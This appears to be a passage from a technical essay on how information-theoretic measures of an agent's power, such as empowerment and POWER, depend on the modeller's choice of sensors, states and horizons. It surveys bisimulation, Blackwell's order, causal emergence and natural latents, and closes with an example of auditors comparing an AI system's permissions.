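A one-to-one renaming leaves empowerment unchanged in every state. The names only index the terms of the mutual information, so renaming reorders the terms without changing their values or their sum. Each distribution over the old action names corresponds to one over the new names, so the maximum over distributions is also the same.

The modeller can even rename the actions differently in each state, as long as the agent knows which state it is in. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) proves a related result for agents that maximise a version of empowerment whose inputs are whole policies. In the paper's example, button A means jump and button B means crouch in one version of a game, and the other version swaps them. Each policy such an agent uses either jumps in both versions or crouches in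 both.

The drinks machine with swapped wires is a different matter, because there the world changed and not just its description.

### Coarser readings

Now suppose the modeller replaces the reading O with a coarser one, f(O), which merges some readings. The data-processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source:

I(A; f(O)) ≤ I(A; O)

To prove it, we can split the information that both readings together carry about the actions in two ways:

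I(A; O, f(O)) = I(A;O) + I(A; f(O) | O) = I(A; f(O)) + I(A; O | f(O))

The term I(A; f(O) | O) is zero because O determines f(O). The term I(A; O | f(O)) cannot be negative, so I(A; O) is at least as large as I(A; f(O)). This holds for every distribution over actions, and therefore for the maximum, so coarsening the sensor cannot increase empowerment.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) use the same proof for a variant of empowerment in which an agent edits its own model of the world. If n possible edits lead to n different models, the agent's empowerment is log₂ n bits. If the analyst distinguishes the models only by which goals the agent can achieve with them, and those goals are the same for all n models, its empowerment is 0 bits.

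Merging two readings does not reduce empowerment if they are equally good evidence about what the agent did. Bastankhah and colleagues describe a door that is open or locked with equal probability when the agent arrives. Every route to the door leads to both readings equally often, so merging them does not reduce the empowerment of an agent elsewhere. But an agent standing at the door can do much more if it is open, so merging the same two states can be unsafe when they are starting points, even though it is safe when they are outcomes.

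Coarsening never raises empowerment, but it can change how states rank, because some states can lose more than others. For example, if an agent at X can reach any of four houses on one street and an agent at Y can reach either of two houses on different streets, X has higher empowerment when the sensor records the house, but Y has higher empowerment when it records only the street.

| Sensor reports | X | Y |
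|---|---|---|
| The house | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The street | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the new sensor merges at most k readings into one, no state loses more than log₂ k bits, because the term I(A; O | f(O)) is at most log₂ k. A state that leads another by more than log₂ k bits therefore stays ahead. Here k is 4, so only leads above 2 bits are guaranteed to survive, and X led by 1 bit.

The inequality also means that empowerment is never a reason to prefer a coarser sensor. People do seem to have such reasons. Dai and colleagues asked 70 participants to work out causal rules and let them choose at each step whether to see effects on a scale of eight, four or two levels. Participants chose four levels in 43% of decisions, eight in 38% and two in 19%. To account for such choices, Dai and colleagues score a model by which goals it helps to achieve and subtract a penalty for detail.

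### The best and the worst sensor

Taking the lowest or highest empowerment over all possible sensors does not avoid the choice of a sensor, because each value is the same in every state and so cannot rank states. The lowest is always 0, because a sensor that always gives the same reading carries no information. The highest is n log₂ k for n choices among k actions, and a sensor that records the actions, like the action log, gives this value in every state.

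Ruling out these two sensors doesn't solve the problem, because a sensor that reports only the weather also gives 0 bits everywhere if the agent can't affect the weather. The analyst could allow only sensors that read the state of the world and use the one that gives the most bits. By the data-processing inequality, that is the sensor that reports the complete state, so the result depends on what the analyst included in the state. An average over all sensors needs a weight for each, and even with equal weights the average depends on how the analyst lists the sensors.

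### Weather and other things beyond control

Adding the weather to a sensor that already reports everything else does not change empowerment. Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts: features the agent can influence, features it can't influence but that affect those it can, and features that do neither. A frozen lock would belong to the second group and the colour of the clouds to the third. They prove that the third group adds nothing to empowerment, and that an agent can reach maximum empowerment with policies that ignore it.

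They also tested a learning method that approximately maximises empowerment. The tests used a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated kitchen, with random signals added to the observations. The learned representations varied roughly a thousand times more with the real features than with the random signals.

POWER has no such guarantee if rewards are independent. Suppose the weather randomly becomes sunny or rainy, and stays that way, when the robot leaves the junction for one of the two end rooms. Empowerment at the junction is still 1 bit. But if each combination of room and weather has its own independent reward, POWER falls from 2/3 to 37/60, as in the earlier example with unreliable actions.

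The result for empowerment requires the agent to observe the full state. Suppose a robot can turn a switch on or off, and its only sensor detects whether the switch matches a randomly flickering light (both on or both off). If the light is on half the time, the sensor reading carries no information about the switch, and the robot has 0 bits of empowerment. Adding a second sensor that detects whether the light is on raises this to 1 bit, although the robot cannot influence the light.

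A student who writes a blog that nobody reads controls every word of it but can't affect the weather. Discarding what the agent can't affect therefore removes the weather from the model but leaves the blog.

### What the agent knows about its situation

Besides the sensor that registers the outcome, the modeller has to decide what the agent knows before it acts. Salge and colleagues compare three versions of empowerment. General, or context-free, empowerment assumes that the agent knows only how likely each state is. Context-dependent empowerment assumes that it knows some context K, such as whether it is north or south of a landmark. State-dependent empowerment assumes that it knows the full state R. Averaged over situations, the three satisfy

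E(free) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R)

Suppose the agent chooses its actions with the same probabilities in every context. Averaging several channels into one blurs the differences between them, so by Jensen's inequality the averaged channel carries no more information than the separate channels do on average. Letting the agent adjust its probabilities to each context cannot lower the separate channels' average. The same reasoning gives the second inequality if each context is a group of states.

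The two lookalike junctions with opposite wiring gave 0 bits to a robot that couldn't tell them apart and 1 bit to a robot that could. A sign that is right about the wiring nine times in ten gives about 0.53 bits.

What the robot knows can also change how junctions rank. A third junction is easy to recognise, but one press in ten goes wrong there, so it gives 0.53 bits whether or not the robot can tell the lookalike junctions apart. It ranks below them if the robot can and above them if it can't.

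Klyubin and colleagues distinguish objective knowledge of the state from subjective knowledge, which comes from the agent's own sensors. An agent can know at most everything it has done and sensed so far. The distinction between objective and subjective knowledge helps to identify artefacts. A value of 0 bits correctly describes what the robot can do on purpose if the robot doesn't know which junction it is at, but it is an artefact if only the analyst doesn't know.

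Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the least detailed context that still gives the full state-dependent value. With ten equally likely junctions, five wired one way and five the other, the robot needs only the 1 bit of information that identifies the wiring, rather than the 3.32 bits that would identify the junction.

### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation is a systematic way to remove unnecessary states from a model. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the idea comes from work by Robin Milner and David Park around 1980 on programs that run at the same time. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) defines it for MDPs. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability into each group of bisimilar states.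 If the modeller designates other outputs, such as a sensor reading, these must match as well.

To find the groups, an algorithm starts with all the states in one group and splits them only when necessary. Suppose the only output from the robot's nine states is whether the lamp is red. The algorithm first separates the state with the red lamp. It then separates the workshop with the lamp off, because one button there turns the lamp red, and next the hall, because two buttons there lead to the workshop. The other six states (the junction, both end rooms, and the workshop with a green, blue or white lamp) stay together because the lamp can never turn red from any of them.

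The table shows the number of groups for four choices of output. It also gives POWER if each group has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Designated output | Groups | POWER, workshop with lamp off | POWER, junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whether the lamp is red | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Location | 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Location and colour | 9 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Bisimulation merges states that differ only in detail that can never affect the designated outputs. If the outputs don't include the student's blog, all states that differ only in the blog's text merge. If the output is what the player sees, the million game-over states that look alike merge. All states merge when there are no outputs. If every variable is an output, none do, so the blog stays in the model.

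Merging bisimilar states does not change empowerment if the designated output is the sensor reading. Each action then leads from two bisimilar states into the same groups with the same probabilities. Every sequence of n actions therefore gives the same distribution over readings from both states, so they have the same n-step empowerment. POWER needs bisimulation to remove distinctions between states that empowerment already ignores through its choice of sensor.

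Bisimulation in this form is also very strict. It compares actions by name, so the two junctions with opposite wiring are not bisimilar even though they offer the same control. It also separates two states that lead to a reward with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance, which is zero only for bisimilar states and grows gradually with differences in rewards and probabilities. A modeller who uses this distance to merge states has to choose how much weight to give each kind of difference and what distance is small enough to ignore.

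Rewards also designate outputs for only one purpose. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that bisimulation based on one reward function can merge states that matter for another. They prove that their method keeps every feature relevant to control if those features change deterministically and if, for any two of their possible values, the agent can reach both in n steps from the same starting point. This removes the dependence on a particular reward, but the method still keeps the blog because it counts as relevant to control.

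### Better for every purpose

Another approach is to look for comparisons on which people agree even when their goals differ. The statistician David Blackwell developed this idea for sources of information in the 1950s. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain his theorem in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. Suppose two channels carry information about the same unknown state, and someone makes a decision after seeing the output of one of them. The second channel is at least as useful as the first for every decision problem exactly when the first is a "garbling" of the second, meaning that one can produce the first channel's output by processing the second's, possibly with added noise.

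One direction of the theorem is easy to prove, because anyone with the better channel can do the processing and then decide as they would have with the worse one. It is harder to prove the converse, that a channel which is never worse must allow such processing.

Blackwell's order needs no weights for different goals, but it leaves many pairs of channels unranked. In one of Rauh and colleagues' examples, the first channel always transmits a 1 correctly but turns a 0 into a 1 one time in ten. The second is the same channel with its inputs swapped. They have the same capacity because they differ only in the names of the inputs. But in the example's decision problem, the first is worth 1.40 and the second 1.45. If the names were swapped in that problem too, the first would be worth more.

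More information doesn't guarantee a better decision either. Another of their examples amounts to a machine in one of three conditions. Two are faults, and a technician scores 1 for correctly treating either, but can gain nothing in the third condition. One gauge carries 0.66 bits about the machine's condition and leads to an average score of 3/8. Another carries 0.31 bits but leads to 1/2, because more of its information is about the two treatable faults. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) likewise objects that comparing capacities doesn't fit into a decision framework.

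Power depends less on what an agent can find out than on what it can bring about. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) studies the counterpart of Blackwell's order for this case, comparing situations with the same outcomes but different actions. Situation X ranks at least as high as situation Y if an agent at X can imitate every action available at Y by choosing among its own actions, at random if necessary. Equivalently, the mixtures of outcome distributions available at X include all those available at Y. An agent that cares only about the outcome then does at least as well at X, whatever its goal. If Y offers a distribution that no mixture at X matches, Y is better for some goal. Tarsney's comparison of situations by the lotteries they offer uses nearly the same idea.

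We can apply this order to the robot's nine states, ignoring delay and comparing only where the robot can end up. The hall ranks above the other eight states, the junction above its two rooms, and the workshop with the lamp off above the four colours. These rankings cover 14 of the 36 possible pairs. The other 22, including the pair of the workshop and the junction, are unranked.

The order is more robust than a count. If an agent at X can imitate everything available at Y, it can still do so after the modeller merges outcomes. Merging can therefore turn a strict ranking into a tie, but not reverse it. Splitting outcomes can leave a ranked pair unranked. In the corridor with a pit, cell 2 ranks above the pit because an agent in cell 2 can still choose to fall in. If the outcome also includes the action log, the two are unranked, because only an agent that starts in the pit can end there after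 moving left and then right. Empowerment treated the two as equal when the log never stopped, which is a stronger claim than leaving them unranked, and more misleading.

Even this order can reverse between two sensors that report different things. Suppose an agent at X can choose between the east and west rooms but always ends up with a red lamp, while an agent at Y can choose between a red and a green lamp but always ends up in the east room. X ranks higher if the sensor reports the room, and Y ranks higher if it reports the lamp. If it reports both, X and Y are unranked.

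A third order, which goes back to Claude Shannon, ranks more pairs because it also lets the user recode the outputs. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* presents it as more suitable for channels than Blackwell's. Under this order the workshop ranks above the junction, because a red lamp can stand for the east room and a green one for the west. This makes sense for sending messages, but a red lamp doesn't help someone who needs to be in the east room. This order also loses the robustness, because the floor sensor reverses the ranking again.

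### Fixed terminals in control theory

Engineers have a measure that doesn't depend on how they describe the inside of a machine. Suppose a device has an input u, an output y and one internal variable x, which follow

x(t+1) = ½x(t) + b·u(t) and y(t) = c·x(t)

The controllability Gramian measures how strongly the input can drive x, and here it equals b²/(1 − ¼). The observability Gramian measures how strongly x affects the output, and it equals c²/(1 − ¼). With b = c = 1, both are 4/3. The square root of their product, also 4/3, is the device's Hankel singular value.

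If an engineer measures x in units a hundred times smaller, b becomes 100 and c becomes 1/100. The first Gramian rises to about 13,333 and the second falls to about 0.00013, but their product and the Hankel singular value stay the same. A device with several internal variables has several such values, which stay the same under any invertible linear change of internal coordinates. Directions that the input can't reach or the output doesn't show have a value of zero.

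Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a similar combination of controllability and observability. The clouds are observable but not controllable, and the blog is controllable but not observable unless someone chooses it as an output. Hankel singular values do not depend on the internal description because the engineer holds the input and output fixed. But if the engineer changes the output from volts to millivolts, the value rises from 4/3 to about 1,333.

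### Could a measure do without a description?

If a measure depends only on the channel from actions to readings, not on their names, and doesn't change when the modeller merges readings, then it has the same value in all situations with the same number of actions. The proof is to merge all the readings into one. Every situation then has the same channel, in which each action leads to the single reading, so the measure has the same value everywhere. Since merging doesn't change the measure, the values must have been equal before the merge too. POWER has the same problem if the modeller may merge states and give each group one reward, as in the first row of the table above.

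An informative measure therefore has to violate one of these conditions. Empowerment depends on which readings the modeller merges. Nasser's order depends on which outcome is which and leaves some pairs unranked. Hankel singular values depend on a fixed choice of inputs and outputs. The theorem does not rule out measures that use further facts about the agent or the world, and it leaves open whether some criterion could single out one description.

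The conclusion that power has no value independent of how the system is described also requires the premise that no set of distinctions is inherently better than the rest. The seven cases support this premise, because the choices that had good answers got them from a body, a question or somebody's goals, but examples can't prove it. Even if the conclusion is true, power isn't a matter of opinion, because a known robot and a precise question can still determine a single correct value.

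Turner and Shimi expect reasonable descriptions to mostly agree in practice, but this is a conjecture. None of these theorems supports it, and the houses and streets example is a small counterexample in which both descriptions are reasonable.

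## Proposals for choosing one description

Power would have a value independent of the choice of description if some criterion singled out one description as the right one. Turner proposed the agent's own encodings, which helps only if someone has specified the agent's interface. Other researchers have looked for a more general criterion, based on either the strength of causes at different scales or the concepts that different observers share. A rival view is that no description is privileged. Even then, an analyst can trust a comparison if every reasonable description supports it.

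### The scale at which causes are strongest

Suppose a cat is in the kitchen, hall or bedroom of a house, or in a locked shed. If it is in the house, it is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms an hour later. If it is in the shed, it stays there. Should a model list all four places, or only "house" and "shed"?

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, would choose the description with the most effective information. This is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when an experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often. With four places, the cat's next place is equally likely to be any of them, so its entropy H(Y) is 2 bits. Each of the three rooms leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next place and the shed leaves none, for an average of 1.19. Effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81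 bits. With only "house" and "shed", the cat always stays where the experimenter put it, and effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence and takes the coarser model to be the better causal description.

The increase comes from a change in how often the experimenter puts the cat in each place, so it doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, by which merging readings never adds information. Giving "house" and "shed" equal weight means putting the cat in the shed half the time instead of a quarter of the time, and with those weights the four-place model also carries 1 bit. Hoel compares a coarse description to a code that lets a sender get messages through a noisy channel reliably. The channel capacity is 1 bit for both descriptions. Empowerment is a capacity, so an analyst could at most use Hoel's criterion to choose which description to compute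 it with.

The best argument for the criterion is that it rejects bad descriptions as well as overly detailed ones. Jansma and Hoel (2025) point out in *Engineering Emergence* that grouping a computer's transistors at random produces obscure variables with confusing relationships, whereas logic gates and machine code make the computer's workings clear. In a small logic network described in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), one way of merging states raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and another lowers it to 0.18 bits.

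The criterion also removes some duplicates, but not those that persist. If the house has seven rooms instead of three, effective information falls to 0.55 bits for the detailed model but remains 1 bit for "house" and "shed". For the nine game-over screens and three other end states from Pac-Man, each of which stays the same forever, effective information is log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits for the full list and 2 bits if the nine screens are merged, so the criterion favours the longer list.

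Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence is impossible if every state has exactly one successor and one predecessor, and leaves open whether this is true of physics. If it is, the criterion selects the atom-by-atom description, the kind of model in which Ofer expected POWER to become flat.

*Causal Emergence* (Eberhardt and Lee, 2022) makes two criticisms. One is that merging states can make an intervention ambiguous. In another of Hoel's examples, the criterion merges seven states with different effects. One of them leads to a certain state with probability 2/7, while another never leads to it. Hoel defines an intervention on the merged state as an equal mixture of interventions on its members. This gives a definite number, but the number can mislead. For example, if a model merges guest and administrator accounts into "has an account", the average matches neither a guest's access nor an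 administrator's.

The other criticism is that the chosen description depends on whether the analyst merges states before or after looking further ahead. Suppose the cat now stays in its room with probability 0.7 each hour and moves to each of the other two rooms with probability 0.15.

| Effective information | One hour ahead | Two hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Four places | 1.11 bits | 0.90 bits |
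| House and shed | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |

No other way of merging the places does better at either interval. An analyst who chooses a description for one hour and then looks two hours ahead keeps all four places, while one who first works out where the cat will be in two hours and then chooses a description keeps only two. The horizon must therefore be fixed before the criterion can be used to choose a description.

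*A Law of Emergence* (Chen, 2025), a single-author preprint, has the same limitation. Chen argues that in systems with local interactions, effective information peaks at a middle scale, because averaging removes noise but a very large block cannot respond as a whole within one time step. In a simulated magnet, effective information rose from 0.03 bits for single cells to 1.46 bits for blocks 16 cells wide, then fell to 1.08 bits for blocks 32 cells wide. A second simulation, of agents that leave trails, gives much weaker evidence, because its peak of 0.86 bits is only 0.10 above the next-highest value and each value has a standard error of 0.05. Chen tested only one time step and expects the scale of the peak to change with the horizon.

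Hoel (2025) revised the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* and stopped using effective information to detect emergence, partly because critics objected to the equal weights and partly because the measure picks out only one scale. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1. Determinism is high if each state has few possible successors, and specificity is high if different states lead to different successors. With equal weights, the score is effective information divided by log₂ n, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

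For the cat that moves completely at random, the score is 0.41 with four places, 0.58 if we merge two of the rooms, and 1 with just "house" and "shed". Hoel credits each scale with the amount it adds to the score, here 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. Jansma and Hoel extend the calculation to every possible way of merging states. A system with eight states has 4,140 of them.

The new score removes the reversal in the table, because "house" and "shed" score 1 at both intervals while the four places score 0.56 and 0.45. But it does this by leaving out the number of options, so a light switch and a dial with 256 settings both score 1. In Hoel's 2016 paper, the switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8, which Hoel counted as an advantage of the measure. The new score can also be higher for a description that hides some control. Someone who can put the cat from the table in any of the four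 places has 1.22 bits of one-hour empowerment if the sensor reports which place the cat is in, but only 1 bit if it reports "house" or "shed".

Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply to the revised theory. They still use equal weights at every scale, though they argue that causal emergence can occur without them. Interventions can still be ambiguous, because Jansma and Hoel allow states that behave differently to be merged, though they report that checking for this made no significant difference to their results. They also abandon the aim of selecting one description. Hoel now holds that a system is best described by all the scales that contribute to its causal workings, and he offers no rule for combining the values of power computed at each.

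### Variables that different observers share

Temperature is useful to almost anyone who studies a gas, whatever else they believe about it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement. A latent variable is one that an observer does not see directly but uses to explain what they do see. Alice and Bob both observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them, but Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell study when Λᴮ determines Λᴬ.

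Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent's value. Alice's latent must also satisfy redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A latent that satisfies both is called natural. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature (redundancy), and the details of two distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature (mediation).

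If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. We can compute Alice's latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. If every latent Bob might use determines Alice's latent, then X₁ alone must determine Alice's latent, and so must X₂ alone.

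The theorem also holds approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Knowing the results of the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

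The practical case for natural latents is that concepts already seem to converge. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn words from a few examples, and that neural networks appear to contain concepts people recognise. If two auditors used natural latents over the same observations, their variables would match one to one, so swapping one for the other as a sensor would only rename the sensor's values. Both auditors would then calculate the same empowerment, provided they agreed on how the agent's actions affect the variable.

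That proviso matters because Alice and Bob could agree about what they will observe and still disagree about what would happen if an agent acted differently. In Zhang's example of a server with a hidden mode, two models fit the same records but imply that different commands help. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss power, and their theorem contains no actions.

Latents that match only approximately can also give different values for empowerment. Suppose two gauges at a power plant both show "normal" in 999 of 1,000 records. In the remaining record, both show alarm 1 or both show alarm 2, with equal probability. Alice's latent has three values, but Bob's has only "normal" and "alarm". On average, Bob's latent leaves only 0.001 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, so the translation is almost perfect by this measure. But an operator who can set off either alarm at will has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits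 of empowerment with Alice's latent as the sensor and 1 bit with Bob's. The gap arises because Wentworth and Lorell weight errors by how often they usually occur, whereas empowerment depends on what the agent could make happen, even if it is usually rare.

Natural latents may also leave out information that matters. They contain only what X₁ and X₂ both reveal, so if X₁ and X₂ are the contents of two servers, a password stored on just one is not part of any natural latent. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The observers must also first agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, which is itself a modelling choice.

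### No privileged description

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue instead that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame. They start from an existing definition of agency with four properties and argue that deciding whether a system has each property requires a prior commitment. These four commitments make up the reference frame.

| Property | A system has it if | The frame must supply | Why the answer can vary |
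|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | a boundary separates it from its surroundings | the boundary | a stick can count as part of the person holding it |
| Source of action | its actions originate in it | the variables of a causal model | one choice of variables reveals an agent and another does not |
| Normativity | goals or norms guide it | a test of which goals are meaningful | a broken thermostat acts as if it wanted 20 °C at all times |
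| Adaptivity | its inputs shape its outputs | the changes that count as adapting | a fixed rule responds to inputs but never changes itself |

The argument about goals is the most general. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone which goal a system has, or whether it has one in any interesting sense. The observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

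These arguments apply only partly to power. Every measure of power requires a boundary and a list of the agent's actions, so the arguments about individuality and the source of action apply directly. POWER and goal-attainment power also require goals, but they measure what the agent could achieve for each candidate goal, so the difficulty of inferring its actual goal from behaviour matters less. Adaptivity matters least, because an agent's options do not depend on whether it ever changes its behaviour. Measures of power also require a time horizon, which is not among the four commitments.

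A larger problem is that dependence on a frame does not make the choice of frame arbitrary. Abel and colleagues call the commitments arbitrary, but several of their claims establish only that some systems admit two plausible frames. One frame may still be better for a given system and purpose. Some frames are wrong, such as the one in Tsiokos's null test that treats an outside schedule as the agent's choice. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof, no precise definition of a frame and no established principle for choosing one. They suggest that frames might be chosen by their usefulness for prediction or explanation.

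A claim can depend on a frame and still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 kilometres per hour relative to the ground, and anyone can check both statements. "The robot has 2 bits in the workshop, over one press, with a camera that reports colour" is just as checkable. Tsiokos similarly makes every measurement relative to a choice of outputs and a horizon, and denies that this is an arbitrary effect of the observer, because those choices specify what is being measured.

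Someone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other, but no general rule converts power this way. Two people who use different frames can therefore both be right without being able to derive one result from the other. For example, the robot's power with the floor sensor is 0 bits however many colours the lamp has, so that result doesn't determine its power with the camera.

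### Comparisons that hold in every admissible description

Even without a conversion rule, some comparisons come out the same under every description that anyone would seriously defend. A situation can therefore count as giving more power than another if at least one of these descriptions ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. If all of them rank the two equally, the situations count as equal. All other pairs stay unranked.

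In the earlier example, three rooms are one step from A, and ten rooms are two steps from B, through a corridor. The agent never leaves a room it has entered. Suppose there is also a situation C with two rooms, each one step away, and that one step and two steps are both admissible horizons.

| Situation | Empowerment, one step | Empowerment, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
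| B | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |
| C | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The rule ranks A above C because A ranks higher at both horizons. It doesn't rank B against either A or C, because B ranks last over one step and first over two. If the analyst could justify using only the two-step horizon, the complete order would be B, A, C.

Blackwell's order works the same way, but it requires agreement across every possible decision problem instead of every admissible description. Both orders are reliable because they leave many pairs unranked. Including a constant sensor or an action log among the descriptions does not reverse any ranking, because each gives all situations the same value.

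The rule can no longer rank a pair if an admissible description reverses their order, as the street sensor did for the houses. If A's three rooms are all on one floor and C's two rooms are on different floors, a sensor that reports only the floor gives 0 bits at A and 1 bit at C. If this sensor is admissible, no pair is ranked any more. Adding descriptions can eliminate a ranking and excluding them can create one, so the result depends on who decides which descriptions are admissible.

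Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, face the same issue in a general theory of emergence. They compare a detailed description with a coarser one on several properties at once. In one of their examples, reducing a shape from 81 corners to 9 improves one measure of symmetry and worsens another, so the coarser description does not count as an overall improvement. They also show that a fixed standard for the best description need not pick out only one. They leave each scientific community to decide which descriptions are admissible.

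That is reasonable for a branch of science with shared purposes, but parties to a dispute about power may have opposite interests. Someone who claims that A gives more power than C should have to explain every description they excluded, and someone who uses the floor sensor to block that claim should have to explain why anyone would care only about floors. A firefighter might have a good answer, since the lower floor may be the only way out. The sensor should not count if the only reason for including it is that it reverses the ranking.

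### Two auditors and one AI system

Suppose two auditors examine an AI system before and after an update. Before the update, the system can put a company's files in any of eight states with one action, but it cannot make payments. The first auditor, whose sensor reports the state of the files, calculates that the system has 3 bits of power, while the second, whose sensor reports only payments, calculates 0 bits.

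In June, the company lets the system make any of three payments. The company considers two versions of the update. The generous version leaves the system's control over the files unchanged, and the restricted version cuts the number of file states the system can produce from eight to four.

| Sensor | January | Generous update | Restricted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
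| Payments | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Looking for the scale with the strongest causes won't help the auditors agree on whether the system gained power until they share a detailed model, because each would otherwise search among different descriptions. Suppose their shared model covers both files and payments, and both kinds of record last. Effective information is then highest when the model keeps all the detail. The restricted system has seven distinguishable outcomes, four for the files and three for the payments, compared with eight in January, so its power falls from 3 to 2.81 bits. But suppose the model also records which of two accounts each payment came from, and the system can choose the account. There are then ten outcomes and its power rises to 3.32 bits, so the auditors still have to agree on whether the account matters.

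Natural latents could give two observers a common vocabulary. A payment appears in both the company's ledger and the bank's records, so observers who study those records have good reason to arrive at the same variable. They would then mean the same thing by "payment", but they could still disagree about whether payments matter more than files.

If no description is privileged, the two auditors can still agree on every number in the table, and so agree that the restricted system has less control over files and more over payments. That may be all a company needs to decide on permissions. But the question of whether the system gained power has no answer until someone specifies which kind of power they mean.

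Requiring all admissible descriptions to agree gives a definite answer for the generous update. The system gained power, because one auditor finds a gain and neither finds a loss. The auditors could have ruled out a loss without computing anything. If an update only adds actions and leaves the effects of the old ones unchanged, empowerment cannot fall with any sensor or at any horizon, because the agent can always ignore the new actions. The same is true of POWER, and of goal-attainment power if the agent pursues each goal as well as it can.

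For the restricted update, the auditors find opposite changes, so the rule gives no verdict. Most real updates probably resemble this one, since companies often add some permissions while tightening others. A company that wants to avoid reporting a gain could also prevent a verdict on purpose, by removing a trivial permission whenever it adds an important one and insisting on a sensor that registers the loss.
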